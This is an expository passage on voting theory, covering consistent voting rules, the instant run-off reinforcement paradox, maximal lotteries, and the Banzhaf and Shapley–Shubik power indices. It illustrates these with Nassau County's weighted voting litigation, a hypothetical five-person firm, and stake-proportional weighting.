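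In the 1970s, John Smith and H. Peyton Young independently showed that scoring rules are essentially the only consistent voting rules. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) set out Young's version in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*. It covers rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, and that let a large enough group get its way against a small one. Such a rule is consistent if and only if it is a scoring rule. Without the large-group condition, a consistent rule can also use a second scoring rule to break ties.

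### An instant run-off that reverses two wins

Instant run-off isn't a scoring rule, so its merged result must sometimes contradict the separate ones. In one example, two districts of 17 voters choose between A, B and C.

| Ranking | District 1 | District 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B > A > C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C > B > A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B > C > A | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| C > A > B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
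| First to drop out | B | C | A |
| Final round | A beats C, 9–8 | A beats B, 9–8 | B beats C, 22–12 |

A wins both districts when they are counted separately but is eliminated first when their ballots are counted together. In District 1, A has one more first choice than B, so B is eliminated and B's supporters move to A. The same happens in District 2, with C eliminated instead of B. But B has many first choices in District 2 and C has many in District 1, so in the combined count B and C have 12 each and A has only 10.

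The combined result is arguably better, because B would beat A by 20 to 14 and C by 22 to 12 in head-to-head votes among all 34 voters. Combining the ballots shows this broad support for B, which the first round in District 1 hid.

The two districts in the example could instead be two sets of weights for the same five people, one for each ranking. Their weights would be 5/17, 4/17, 8/17, 0 and 0 under one measure, and 5/17, 0, 0, 8/17 and 4/17 under the other. A wins under each measure, but B wins if the group averages the weights and then holds one instant run-off. Averaging can therefore overturn agreement between the measures under instant run-off, though it can't for yes-or-no motions or scoring rules.

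McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, found an example in a 2022 election for the Alaska Senate. Cathy Giessel beat Roger Holland and Roselynn Cacy after a first round in which 132 votes separated all three. The ballots can be divided into two piles so that Holland wins both, or into two different piles so that Cacy wins both.

These piles are artificial, and there is no evidence that they match real neighbourhoods. McCune and Wilson also calculate that such a division exists in about 25% of large elections with three candidates, if every mix of complete rankings is equally likely. The figure rises to 57% when no candidate has more than half of the first choices. Both figures allow for every possible division of the ballots, so they are a poor guide to how often real districts would produce the paradox. The paradox can't happen if the overall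 winner has more than half of the first choices, or if the candidates drop out in the same order in both parts.

Because of this paradox, election officials using instant run-off can't work out the overall result from a list of local winners. The central office needs to know how many voters chose each ranking. Under plurality voting, it can add up the totals reported by each polling place.

### The conflict with Condorcet's criterion

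In the combined election, B would beat each of the other options in a head-to-head vote. Under a criterion that the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in 1785, such an option should win. But Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule can always meet this criterion and also be consistent.

Brandt and colleagues give a short proof with nine voters, which Keyvan Kardel found. Six voters form the first group, with two for each of these rankings:

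- A > B > C
- B > C > A
- C > A > B

In this group A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4 to 2, so no option beats both others. The rule still has to choose a winner, so suppose it chooses A. (If it chooses B or C, relabelling the options gives the same argument.)

The second group has three voters, two with A > C > B and one with C > A > B. A beats B by 3 to 0 and C by 2 to 1, so A must win by Condorcet's criterion. A has now won both groups, so consistency requires A to win the combined vote. But among all nine voters, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so Condorcet's criterion requires C to win.

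Brandt and colleagues found by computer that eight voters are enough to cause a conflict if consistency also requires the combined electorate to choose exactly the winners that its parts share. Some rules can avoid the conflict with seven voters. If the rule must also treat all voters alike and all options alike, five voters are enough to cause it.

### A way out by lottery

The proof assumes that the first group must pick one option or declare a tie between several. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, show that the conflict disappears if a rule can give each option a probability of winning. In the example, the first group would give A, B and C a one-third chance each, and the second would choose A with certainty. The two groups no longer agree on an outcome, so the consistency condition doesn't apply when they combine, and C can win.

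Their solution is the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras first described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in more detail in 1984. For any two options x and y, let M(x, y) be the share of the vote that prefers x to y, minus the share that prefers y to x. A lottery that gives each option x a probability pₓ is maximal if, for every option y,

the sum of pₓM(x, y) over all options x is at least zero

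On average, then, the lottery's choice does at least as well as any single option in a head-to-head vote. At least one such lottery, called a maximal lottery, always exists. The proof uses a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and the player whose option wins the head-to-head vote scores the difference in votes. The game is the same for both players, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that each can choose by a lottery that doesn't lose on average, whatever the other player names.

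Maximal lotteries are consistent for the same reason averages are. If the sum above is at least zero in two electorates, it is at least zero in the combined electorate, because the combined M is an average of the two separate values. The rule also meets Condorcet's criterion, because an option that beats all the others head to head wins for certain.

The rule depends only on the share of the vote behind each ranking, so the firm can use it with weighted ballots. Suppose the firm uses its averaged weights and the members rank the three candidates for director as follows.

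| Voters | Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fay > Gil > Hana | 40.0% |
| Ben and Dev | Gil > Hana > Fay | 33.3% |
| Cleo and Eve | Hana > Fay > Gil | 26.7% |

Fay beats Gil by 33.3 points, Gil beats Hana by 46.7, and Hana beats Fay by 20. In a three-candidate cycle like this, the lottery gives each candidate a probability of winning proportional to the margin between the other two, so Fay wins with probability 46.7%, Gil with 20% and Hana with 33.3%. The lottery's average margin against each of the three candidates is zero.

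Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both consistency and a condition about similar candidates. Two candidates are similar if every voter ranks them next to each other. Adding the second must not change any other candidate's chances, and the two must divide their combined probability as they would if they were the only candidates. Without lotteries, no reasonably decisive rule can satisfy both consistency and this condition.

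The original proof used fractions of an electorate. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend it to ordinary elections with a finite number of voters. They also show that the theorem requires infinitely many possible options, because other rules satisfy both conditions when the number is finite.

### What the lottery costs

The drawback is that chance sometimes decides. Brandl and colleagues accept that this would be very controversial in a presidential election, though ancient Athens filled many public offices by lot. They think it suits small decisions that people make repeatedly, such as where colleagues have lunch, because luck evens out over time. A group can also use the probabilities as shares instead of choosing a winner, for example to split a budget among three projects.

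Chance matters only when no option beats all the others, and studies of real political elections suggest this is uncommon. But a group that chooses one director every five years can't count on luck evening out, and its members may prefer a safe compromise to a gamble.

People can also sometimes gain by misstating their preferences, although not when one option beats all the others. The main alternative is to draw one voter at random and let that person choose. In a weighted vote, each voter's chance of being drawn would equal their share of the total weight. Nobody could gain by lying, but voters holding 49% of the weight would have a 49% chance of defeating the other 51%, even with only two options.

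A maximal lottery can also leave a voter worse off after that voter gains weight. Suppose Ana's weight rises from 40% to 45%, with the extra taken from Ben and Dev, while everyone's rankings stay the same. Fay's chance of winning stays at 46.7%, Gil's falls from 20% to 10%, and Hana's rises from 33.3% to 43.3%. Ana ranks Hana last, so this change makes Ana worse off.

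## Does more weight mean more power?

In a yes-or-no vote, a member can have weight but no influence. In 1958 the Council of the European Economic Community gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

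Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, point out that Luxembourg gained power in 1973, when three more countries joined, even though its share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%. The new weights included odd numbers, so its two votes could now change the result.

The usual way to measure this kind of power is to count decisive votes. With n voters, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. If voter i is decisive in dᵢ of them, the Banzhaf measure of that voter's power is

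βᵢ = dᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

In the 1958 Council, France was decisive in 10 of the 32 possible combinations of the other members' votes, Belgium in 6 and Luxembourg in none. A dictator would be decisive in all 32 and have a power of 1.

The measure treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a fair coin. On that assumption, a voter is on the winning side with probability (1 + βᵢ)/2. Luxembourg, with βᵢ = 0, would therefore be on the winning side half the time purely by chance.

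Unlike normalised weights, these figures don't usually sum to one. Dividing them by their total gives each voter's share of the power, but the shares don't show how often each voter is decisive. Three voters are each decisive in a quarter of cases if they need unanimity and in half if they decide by majority, yet each has a third of the power under both rules.

### Three members without influence in Nassau County

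Nassau County, New York, had a board of six supervisors who represented towns and cities of very different sizes. Course slides from the University of Alabama at Birmingham list how many votes each had in 1964. A motion needed 58 of the 115 votes to pass.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Decisive in (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead, first member | 31 | 27.0% | 16 |
| Hempstead, second member | 31 | 27.0% | 16 |
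| Oyster Bay | 28 | 24.3% | 16 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 18.3% | 0 |
| Long Beach | 2 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 1.7% | 0 |

Any two of the three largest members had at least 59 votes, which was enough to win. One of them with all three smaller members had at most 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56, which fell short. So a majority of the three largest members decided every vote, and North Hempstead's 21 votes gave it no more power than Glen Cove's two.

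John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used this kind of count in his 1965 article "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work". Lionel Penrose, a British scientist, had published the same idea in 1946, but few people had noticed. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) defined voting power as "the ability to affect decisions through the process of voting".

The courts soon took up the idea, and *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (Spatt, 1993), a federal ruling, recounts the long legal argument that followed. In 1967, in a case about two other counties, New York's highest court held that a legislator's power was the chance of casting a decisive vote, and that this should roughly match the share of the population the legislator represented. A member with 60% of the people and 60% of the votes would have all the power, so proportional votes could break the rule. The court warned that judges might end up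 in a "mathematical quagmire", but it required counties to test their weights by computer.

### The problem of a town with most of the people

Nassau County was an especially hard case because more than half of its people lived in Hempstead, but the county charter barred any town from having more than half of the votes. In 1970 the state's highest court struck down an arrangement that gave Hempstead 49.6% of the votes although it had 57.12% of the people (*League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board*, OpenJurist).

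The county tried again in 1972, with 130 votes and a majority set at 71.

| Member | Share of people | Votes | Decisive in (of 32) | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead, two members | 56.2% | 35 each | 15 each | 55.6% |
| Oyster Bay | 23.1% | 32 | 11 | 20.4% |
| North Hempstead | 16.5% | 23 | 7 | 13.0% |
| Long Beach | 2.3% | 3 | 3 | 5.6% |
| Glen Cove | 1.8% | 2 | 3 | 5.6% |

The shares of power were fairly close to the shares of population, but Hempstead's 70 votes were one short of the number needed to pass a motion. A trial court objected that a town with most of the people still couldn't pass anything alone. The state's highest court approved the plan in 1973 because the gaps between power and population seemed small enough. There was no good way to satisfy both courts, because one more vote would have let Hempstead's members pass every motion together and left the other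 towns with no power.

The table also assumes that Hempstead's two members vote independently, although the same town elected both. If they always vote together, they act as one member with 70 votes, who needs the support of any one other member to win. That member is decisive in 15 of the 16 combinations of the others' votes, and each of the others is decisive in only one. Hempstead's share of the power rises to 79%, and Oyster Bay's falls to 5%, the same as Glen Cove's. Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding up voters' power like money, because the figures hold only while everyone votes separately.

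Under new weights in 1982, Long Beach had seven votes and Glen Cove had six, but Long Beach had about three times as much power, with 5.8% of the total compared with Glen Cove's 1.9%.

### The 1993 ruling and what New York counties do now

In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled against New York City's Board of Estimate, on which Brooklyn and the far less populous Staten Island had one vote each. The Court compared the number of people per representative and declined to use the Banzhaf index, which it called "theoretical". Eight Nassau County voters then sued the county, arguing that this decision ruled out weights based on Banzhaf's method.

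According to a 2011 New York opinion published by Leagle, the court in the 1993 case found that Nassau County's weighted voting violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The county replaced the board with a legislature of 19 members elected from separate districts.

The ruling did not end weighted voting elsewhere. In *Roxbury Taxpayers v. Delaware County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1995), the US District Court for the Northern District of New York rejected the argument that the two earlier decisions made all weighted voting unconstitutional. According to *Updates and Answers on Redistricting and Re-Weighting County Voting Systems* (Benjamin, Wice and Simons, 2022), 16 of the 57 counties outside New York City still had boards of supervisors, which must weight their votes.

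The Prison Policy Initiative's *Calculating the impact on weighted voting systems* describes counties that give each representative one vote per resident, others that divide the population by a round number to set the number of votes, and others that adjust the votes to change each town's chance of casting the deciding vote. The first two methods are easier to explain to voters, but they can leave a town, like North Hempstead, with votes that can never change the outcome, without anyone noticing.

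### Power in the five-person firm

The firm's members also have very different amounts of power under each count. For any one member, the other four can vote in 16 combinations, and a motion needs more than half of the weight in each count.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By shares | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By pay | 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| By years | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
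| Averaged weights | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All three tallies must pass | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With averaged weights, Cleo has 19.2% of the vote, Ben 18.3% and Dev 15.0%, but they have the same power. Any one of them can join Ana to pass a motion, and without Ana all three have to agree.

Eve has 7.5% of the averaged weight but no power. Her vote would matter only if the others' yes votes came to more than 42.5% but not more than 50%, and no combination of their votes falls in that range. Ana alone has 40.0%, and with any of Ben, Cleo and Dev she has at least 55.0%. Without Ana, two of those three have at most 37.5%, and all three have 52.5%. Eve would still have no power if the firm paid her a little more or she served another year.

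Eve does better when all three tallies must pass, even though she has no shares and so can't affect the share tally. If Ana and Ben vote yes and Cleo and Dev vote no, the motion already has enough shares but only 45% by pay and by years. A yes from Eve takes it past half in both.

Ana's power falls from 12 under averaging to 9 under the multiple majority, but the others don't gain what she loses. The total number of decisive positions falls from 24 to 21, because motions fail more often and one vote can change the result in fewer cases.

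### The Shapley–Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different measure in 1954. In their model, voters join the supporters of a motion one at a time, in a random order, and the voter who brings the group up to the quota is pivotal. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. Each order has exactly one pivotal voter, so the voters' indices sum to one.

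It can also be written as a count of decisive positions that gives some more importance than others. If s other voters support the motion when voter i is decisive, that combination adds

s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

to the voter's index. Very small and very large groups of supporters therefore count for more than middling ones.

When all three of the firm's tallies must pass, the five members can join in 120 orders.

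| Member | Pivotal in (of 120) | Shapley–Shubik index | Share of Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 64 | 53.3% | 42.9% |
| Ben | 24 | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| Cleo | 14 | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| Dev | 14 | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| Eve | 4 | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Ana has a veto, so a large group often lacks only her vote to win, and this gives her a higher score on the Shapley–Shubik index than on the other measure. With averaged weights, the two measures happen to agree, at 50% for Ana and 16.7% each for Ben, Cleo and Dev.

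Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two indices measure different things. The Banzhaf measure concerns influence over whether a motion passes. The Shapley–Shubik index estimates how much of a fixed prize each voter could expect if the winners bargained over how to divide it. The sociologist James Coleman had similarly argued in 1971 that most groups vote on actions that affect everyone, and that the winners have no pot of money to share.

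But the Shapley–Shubik index can also be interpreted without a prize. Suppose voters have preferred positions on a scale, such as how much to spend on a new office, and every order of those positions is equally likely. Napel (2017) explains in *Voting Power* that the index then gives the chance that each voter's preferred position wins. He recommends the Banzhaf measure for proposals that arrive from outside and can't be changed, and the Shapley–Shubik index for proposals that someone adjusts along such a scale to win support.

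The two measures always rank voters in the same order for any single weighted count, but they can rank them differently when a proposal has to pass several counts.

### Power in separate chambers

Suppose a proposal must pass two chambers with no members in common. A member of the first chamber is then decisive only if that member would be decisive within the chamber and the second chamber passes the proposal. Since the Banzhaf measure assumes that everyone votes independently, these two probabilities multiply:

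power under the joint rule = power in own chamber × chance that the other chamber passes the proposal

The second factor is the same for every member of the first chamber, so adding another chamber reduces each member's power by the same proportion. In 1998, Dan Felsenthal, Moshé Machover and William Zwicker made this a requirement for measures of power and called it the bicameral postulate. Molinero, Monsó and Samaniego (2026) state it formally in *Principal Component Analysis and Power Indices*.

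The Shapley–Shubik index can break the requirement that adding a voter with a veto leaves the other voters' relative power unchanged. Suppose X has two votes on a council, Y and Z have one each, and a proposal needs three. X is pivotal in four of the six possible voting orders and Y in one, a ratio of 4 to 1. If a president must also approve every proposal, X is pivotal in ten of the 24 orders and Y in two, so the ratio rises to 5 to 1. The ratio doesn't change if power is measured by the combinations of the others' votes in which a member is decisive. X is decisive in three of four combinations and Y in one without the president, and in three of eight and one of eight with the president.

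| Ratio of X's power to Y's | Council alone | With a president |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf measure | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 4 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

When the president is added, voters tend to reach the quota later in the order. By then Y and Z have often both joined, and the only supporter still missing is someone with a veto, such as X.

Sometimes the two measures disagree about who has more power. Napel mentions a rule with two chambers of four members. In the first, a proposal needs two of the four votes. In the second, one member has two votes, the others have one each, and a proposal needs three votes. A member of the first chamber is decisive in 18.8% of cases, and a one-vote member of the second in 17.2%. The Shapley–Shubik index reverses the order, giving them 9.3% and 10.5%.

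The bicameral postulate seems reasonable for a measure of influence, because the president doesn't change how the council counts its votes. It is less obvious for a measure of bargaining strength, since a new player with a veto may affect each player's position differently. Another test is that a voter who takes over another's votes should never end up with a smaller share of the power. The Shapley–Shubik index passes this test, but shares of Banzhaf power can fail it.

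### When one ballot enters several counts

The multiplication above doesn't work for the firm's three tallies, because they count the same five ballots and are not independent.

Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the tallies, but averaging a member's power across the separate tallies doesn't give their power under either method, even when each tally is weighted by its importance. If the three tallies are equally important, Ana's average is (16 + 3 + 10)/3, or 9.7 of the 16 combinations, and Eve's is 1.7. With averaged weights, Ana is decisive in 12 combinations and Eve in none.

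In *A Priori Voting Power When One Vote Counts in Two Ways* (2011), Nicholas Miller found this mistake in Banzhaf's own work. Banzhaf had studied a plan for American presidential elections in which a candidate would win one electoral vote for each congressional district carried and two for each state. Each person's ballot would count in both a district and a state. Banzhaf calculated a ballot's power through the district and through the state separately, then added the two figures.

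Miller illustrates the problem using nine voters in three districts of three. Each district gives one electoral vote to its winner, and the candidate with the most ballots overall gets a bonus.

| Bonus for the overall winner | True power of each voter | Power found by adding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| One electoral vote | 26.2% | 29.0% |
| Two electoral votes | 27.3% | 33.0% |
| Four or more | 27.3% | 27.3% |

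(With a bonus of one, the candidates can tie at two electoral votes each, and Miller counts a voter who makes or breaks a tie as half decisive.)

The figure of 33.0% can't be right, because no yes-or-no rule can give nine voters more power on average than majority rule with equal votes. Under that rule, each voter is decisive when the other eight split 4–4, which happens in 70 of the 256 ways they can vote, or 27.3%.

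With a bonus of two, a candidate needs three of the five electoral votes to win. A candidate with at least five of the nine ballots gets the bonus and also wins at least one district, because losing all three would leave the candidate with at most three ballots. So the candidate with the most ballots always wins the election, and the districts never affect the result. Adding nevertheless gives each voter 12.5% for influence through the district and 20.5% for influence through the overall count. The error arises because adding treats the two counts as if each person cast a separate ballot in each and backed opposite candidates half the time.

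The error from adding doesn't disappear in large electorates. Miller simulated 1.2 million elections with 100,035 voters, 45 districts and a bonus of six. Each voter was decisive about 0.247% of the time, but adding gave 0.294%. In a simple majority vote, the figure was 0.252%.

A group that merges counts should therefore calculate power from the final rule. It can apply the whole rule to every combination of votes and record which voters could change the decision by switching their vote. The firm's figures above come from this method.

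### Penrose's square-root law

In many councils, each member represents an electorate. Penrose asked how much power each representative should have for every citizen to have the same indirect influence on the council.

Suppose a town has n voters, where n = 2k + 1, and they decide by majority how their representative will vote. One citizen is decisive if the other 2k split evenly. If each of them tosses a fair coin, the probability is

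(2k)! / (k! × k! × 2²ᵏ)

The fraction counts the ways to choose which k of them vote yes, divided by all the ways they can vote. Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for large factorials, turns this into roughly

√(2 / πn)

where π is about 3.14. In a town with 10,001 voters, each is decisive about 0.80% of the time. In one with 40,001, the figure is about 0.40%. Four times as many voters means half the chance of being decisive, instead of a quarter.

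A citizen's power over the council is this chance multiplied by their representative's power in the council. For citizens everywhere to have equal power, the larger town's representative needs twice as much power as the smaller town's, so a representative's power should grow with the square root of the town's population.

This rule is about power, and giving representatives votes in proportion to the square root of population satisfies it only approximately. The rule also conflicts with the standard New York's courts adopted, that power should be proportional to population. Under that standard, the larger town's representative would have four times the power, and each citizen there would have twice the indirect influence of a citizen in the smaller town. Banzhaf's article on presidential elections includes both steps. Its title comes from the finding that a New Yorker's vote was 3.312 times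 as powerful as a vote cast somewhere else in the United States.

### Are voters like coins?

The square-root law depends heavily on the assumption that people vote as if by tossing coins. If a million people voted that way, the result would almost always fall between 49.9% and 50.1%. Real elections are rarely that close, whatever their size, because the same news, parties and candidates influence many people at once.

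Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi made this objection in 2004. Using results from American and European elections, they found that the chance of one vote being decisive falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, much faster than 1/√n, so the coin model exaggerates how often large electorates are nearly tied. They concluded that giving places votes in proportion to their population is basically fair to citizens, and that the square-root law would give small places too much power.

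The 1/n comes from a slightly different model, in which everyone in a town votes yes with the same probability p, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that the other 2k voters split evenly is then exactly 1/n. In the town with 10,001 voters it is 0.01%, about an eightieth of what the coin model predicts. The same assumption about p also produces the Shapley–Shubik index, so choosing between the two measures depends partly on how alike we assume voters are.

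The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can differ greatly for a company's shareholders. Suppose one investor owns 20% of the shares and a million small investors own the rest. If each small investor votes by tossing a coin, about 40% of the votes go to each side, so the large investor decides almost every motion and has a Banzhaf power close to 1. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the same investor 0.25. Felsenthal and Machover cite research by Dennis Leech, who found in 2002 that the Banzhaf figures for large shareholders were much closer than the Shapley–Shubik figures to experts' judgement of their real power. Random voting may be a better model for scattered small shareholders than for voters in a national election.

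Felsenthal and Machover had already replied to other critics who similarly called the assumptions unrealistic. They agree that the Banzhaf measure doesn't describe anyone's actual power on a particular issue, which depends on alliances, persuasion and how much each side cares. The measure is meant for judging the rules. Two countries with equal votes have equal power under the rules, just as two people can be equal before the law when one is much richer. To isolate what the rules contribute, one has to ignore everything known about who will agree with whom.

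They add that a constitution may last for decades while alliances and issues change unpredictably, so the best available guess is to treat all combinations as equally likely. The measure also provides a baseline that can be compared with a more realistic model to see how much power comes from alliances and how much from the rules.

This reply works well for the most striking results. A voter who is never decisive in any combination has no power however likely each combination is, so Luxembourg, North Hempstead and Eve would have none even if nobody voted at random. The reply is weaker for the square-root law. People who live in the same place tend to vote alike for decades, and a designer can know that without knowing which side they will take. Ignoring this pattern means setting voting power in proportion to the square root of population instead of population itself, and that difference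 is too large to rest on an assumption the evidence contradicts.

### Choosing weights to reach a target

Once a group has decided how much power each member should have, it needs weights that produce it. This is harder than it sounds, because many sets of weights produce the same rule, and a small group has only a few rules to choose from. With three members, the only possible divisions of Banzhaf power, apart from who gets which part, are these:

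- 100%, 0%, 0%
- 50%, 50%, 0%
- 60%, 20%, 20%
- 33.3% each

A group that wants 50%, 30% and 20% will have to settle for something else, and the closest available is 60%, 20% and 20%.

The number of possible rules grows extremely fast with the number of voters. Molinero and colleagues note that mathematicians have counted, for up to nine voters, all the yes-or-no rules in which extra support never hurts a proposal, and there are about 2.9 × 10⁴¹ for nine. Weighted rules are only a small part of these. Napel reported in 2017 that researchers could find the best weighted rule for up to nine voters by listing them all. Other exact methods can handle more voters but may take too long, so for about twelve or more he suggests starting with weights equal to the target and looking for small changes that help.

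New York counties work in much the same way. In a nine-district example by Benjamin and colleagues, votes in proportion to population left the largest district with 12.1% less power than its share of the population warranted. Changing each district's votes by one to three reduced the shortfall to 5.6%. CGR's *Livingston County Weighted Voting* describes a program that tested about a thousand combinations for the county's new weights after the 2020 census.

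A group could hit any target exactly by choosing the quota at random before each vote. Each member would have a weight equal to their target, and the quota would be equally likely to fall anywhere between half and all of the total weight. A member is decisive when the quota is more than the combined weight of the others voting yes, but no more than that total plus the member's own weight. This range is as wide as the member's weight, and averaged over all combinations of the others' votes, the chance that the quota falls within it equals that weight. With the firm's averaged weights, Eve would have exactly 7.5% of the power. But nobody seems to use this rule, perhaps because members would hate to lose a vote with 80% support because the quota happened to be set higher.

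In large groups where no member has a big share of the weight, ratios of power usually come close to ratios of weight. One exception is a group in which one member has a single vote, all the others have two, and a simple majority decides. In a group of four, the member with one vote is never decisive. In a group of five, that member has as much power as each of the others. The result keeps alternating between these two as members are added, however large the group becomes.

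### Computing power in large groups

Trying every combination of votes is easy for five people but takes more than a billion cases for 31. A faster method groups the combinations by their total weight. For Long Beach in 1964, multiply out

(1 + x³¹)(1 + x³¹)(1 + x²⁸)(1 + x²¹)(1 + x²)

with one bracket for each of the other members. The number in front of xᵏ is the number of combinations in which the others cast exactly k yes votes. Long Beach, with two votes and a quota of 58, is decisive when k is 56 or 57. Neither power of x appears in the product, so Long Beach has no power.

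The latest improvement, by Kakimura and Terai, multiplies all the voters' brackets together once, using fast polynomial multiplication, and then divides out one voter's bracket at a time. With n voters and a quota of q votes, the number of steps grows as follows.

| Measure | Earlier methods | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, all voters | nq | n + q log q |
| Shapley–Shubik, all voters | n²q | nq log q |

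For 1,000 voters and a quota of a million votes, the newer method calculates each measure in roughly a fiftieth of the time, if a step takes about as long in both methods.

The calculation still takes longer as the number of votes or voters grows, so it can be slow for a company with billions of shares. Unless P = NP, no method can find exact power quickly for every possible set of weights. A company can instead estimate power by rounding its shareholdings, or by drawing combinations of votes at random and counting how often each shareholder is decisive. With 10,000 draws, the typical error in a Banzhaf figure is at most half a percentage point, however many shareholders there are.

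## What would make unequal weights fair?

A group can calculate how much power its weights give each member, but it still has to decide how much each member should have. People who defend unequal votes usually argue either that some members have more at stake or that some are better judges. Many who defend equal votes reply that giving a person a smaller vote marks them as inferior, however good the resulting decisions are.

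### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and the Common Good*, Berndt Rasmussen (2013) imagines a pub that lets its customers vote on three questions about Friday night. A third of them badly want football on the only screen instead of golf, another third can't stand entrance fees, and the rest are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two thirds slightly prefer the opposite. The pub therefore shows golf, charges for entry and allows smoking, so none of the customers come.

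The pub could have avoided this by weighting each vote by the voter's stake, meaning how much that person stood to gain or lose. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that, in general, people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. (Fleurbaey's publication list also includes a 2009 working paper, "One stake one vote".) A stake depends on how much the decision affects someone's interests, so strong feelings alone don't earn extra votes. Equal votes suit groups whose members have roughly equal stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think citizens do in national elections.

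Suppose three neighbours vote on closing their lane to cars. Lena runs a shop there and has a stake of 5, meaning she will be 5 units better off if the vote goes her way than if it doesn't. Mo and Nina have stakes of 2 each. The closure might bring Lena more customers on foot or lose her the ones who drive, so nobody knows in advance how she will vote. The benefit of a decision is the winners' total stakes minus the losers'. If each neighbour is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, the average benefit is as follows:

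| How they divide | Chance | Benefit with votes of 5, 2 and 2 | Benefit with equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 1/4 | 9 | 9 |
| Lena and one other against the third | 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| Lena against both others | 1/4 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | 5.0 | 4.5 |

If votes are proportional to stakes, the better option always wins here, because the side with more votes also has more to gain. The neighbours still need to vote, since Lena's stake shows how much the closure matters to her but not whether she wants it.

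Equal votes lose the three neighbours a tenth of the possible benefit. *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"* (Azrieli, 2015) studies this loss. If everyone is equally likely to favour a motion and has as much to gain as to lose, the loss grows as stakes become more unequal and shrinks as opinion becomes more one-sided. If each neighbour had a 90% chance of voting yes, equal votes would lose only 2.4%, because Lena would rarely be alone against the other two. With stakes of 4, 3 and 2, equal votes would lose nothing, because any two neighbours would have more at stake than the third. Moderately unequal stakes don't always call for unequal votes.

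Votes of 5, 2 and 2 also let Lena decide everything. The neighbours could instead try to make power proportional to stakes. If a motion needed Lena's support and one other vote to pass, their shares of power would be 60%, 20% and 20%, which is the closest they can get. But the average benefit would fall to 4.75, because Lena would sometimes be denied a closure that mattered more to her than to the other two combined. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that weights, rather than the usual measures of power, should follow stakes. Mo and Nina may find it hard to see a vote as fair if they can never affect it.

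### The theorem behind stake-based weights

In *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, Azrieli and Kim (2014) studied rules for choosing between two options, without payments, under which nobody gains by misstating their preference. They proved that the rule with the highest expected total benefit is a weighted majority rule, with weights based on how much voters can expect to gain from getting their favourite option. They also proved that the weighted majority rules are exactly those that nobody could replace without making some voter worse off, when voters know their own preferences but not other people's.

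Azrieli sets out the formula. Let aᵢ be what voter i gains on average from a motion that they favour, and bᵢ what they lose on average from one that they oppose. A motion should pass if the total of a for the yes voters is greater than the total of b for the no voters. Adding the yes voters' b to both sides gives the rule

the sum of (aᵢ + bᵢ) over the yes voters > b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ

Each voter's weight is therefore aᵢ + bᵢ, and the sum on the right is the quota.

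If Lena gains 3 from a closure that helps the shop but loses 7 from one that hurts it, her weight is 10. Mo and Nina still gain or lose 2 each, so each has a weight of 4. A motion needs more than 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 of the 18 votes, so Lena can block any motion but needs an ally to pass one. This is a reason for a high quota when change can do more harm than good.

The theorem has several assumptions that real groups often break:

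- There are only two options.
- One voter's preference gives no information about another's.
- The group can compare different people's gains and losses.
- The weights reflect average stakes, so they may be wrong for a particular motion.

Azrieli measures a stake by how much a person would pay to get their way. That makes stakes easy to compare, but a rich person may pay more to keep a nice view than a poor person can pay to keep a home. Brighouse and Fleurbaey instead measure stakes by how well people's lives go, and allow extra weight for people who are worse off.

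A group can give that extra weight by scoring each person's well-being as its square root. Suppose a motion would raise a poor person's well-being from 1 to 4, and its defeat would raise a rich person's from 100 to 110. The poor person's score would rise by 1 and the rich person's by about 0.49, so the poor person would have about twice the weight despite the smaller gain. Weights like these always favour the option with the higher total score. They can't produce a voting cycle, because the totals rank all the options. But the group would need new weights for each pair of options.

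### Do shares, pay and years measure stakes?

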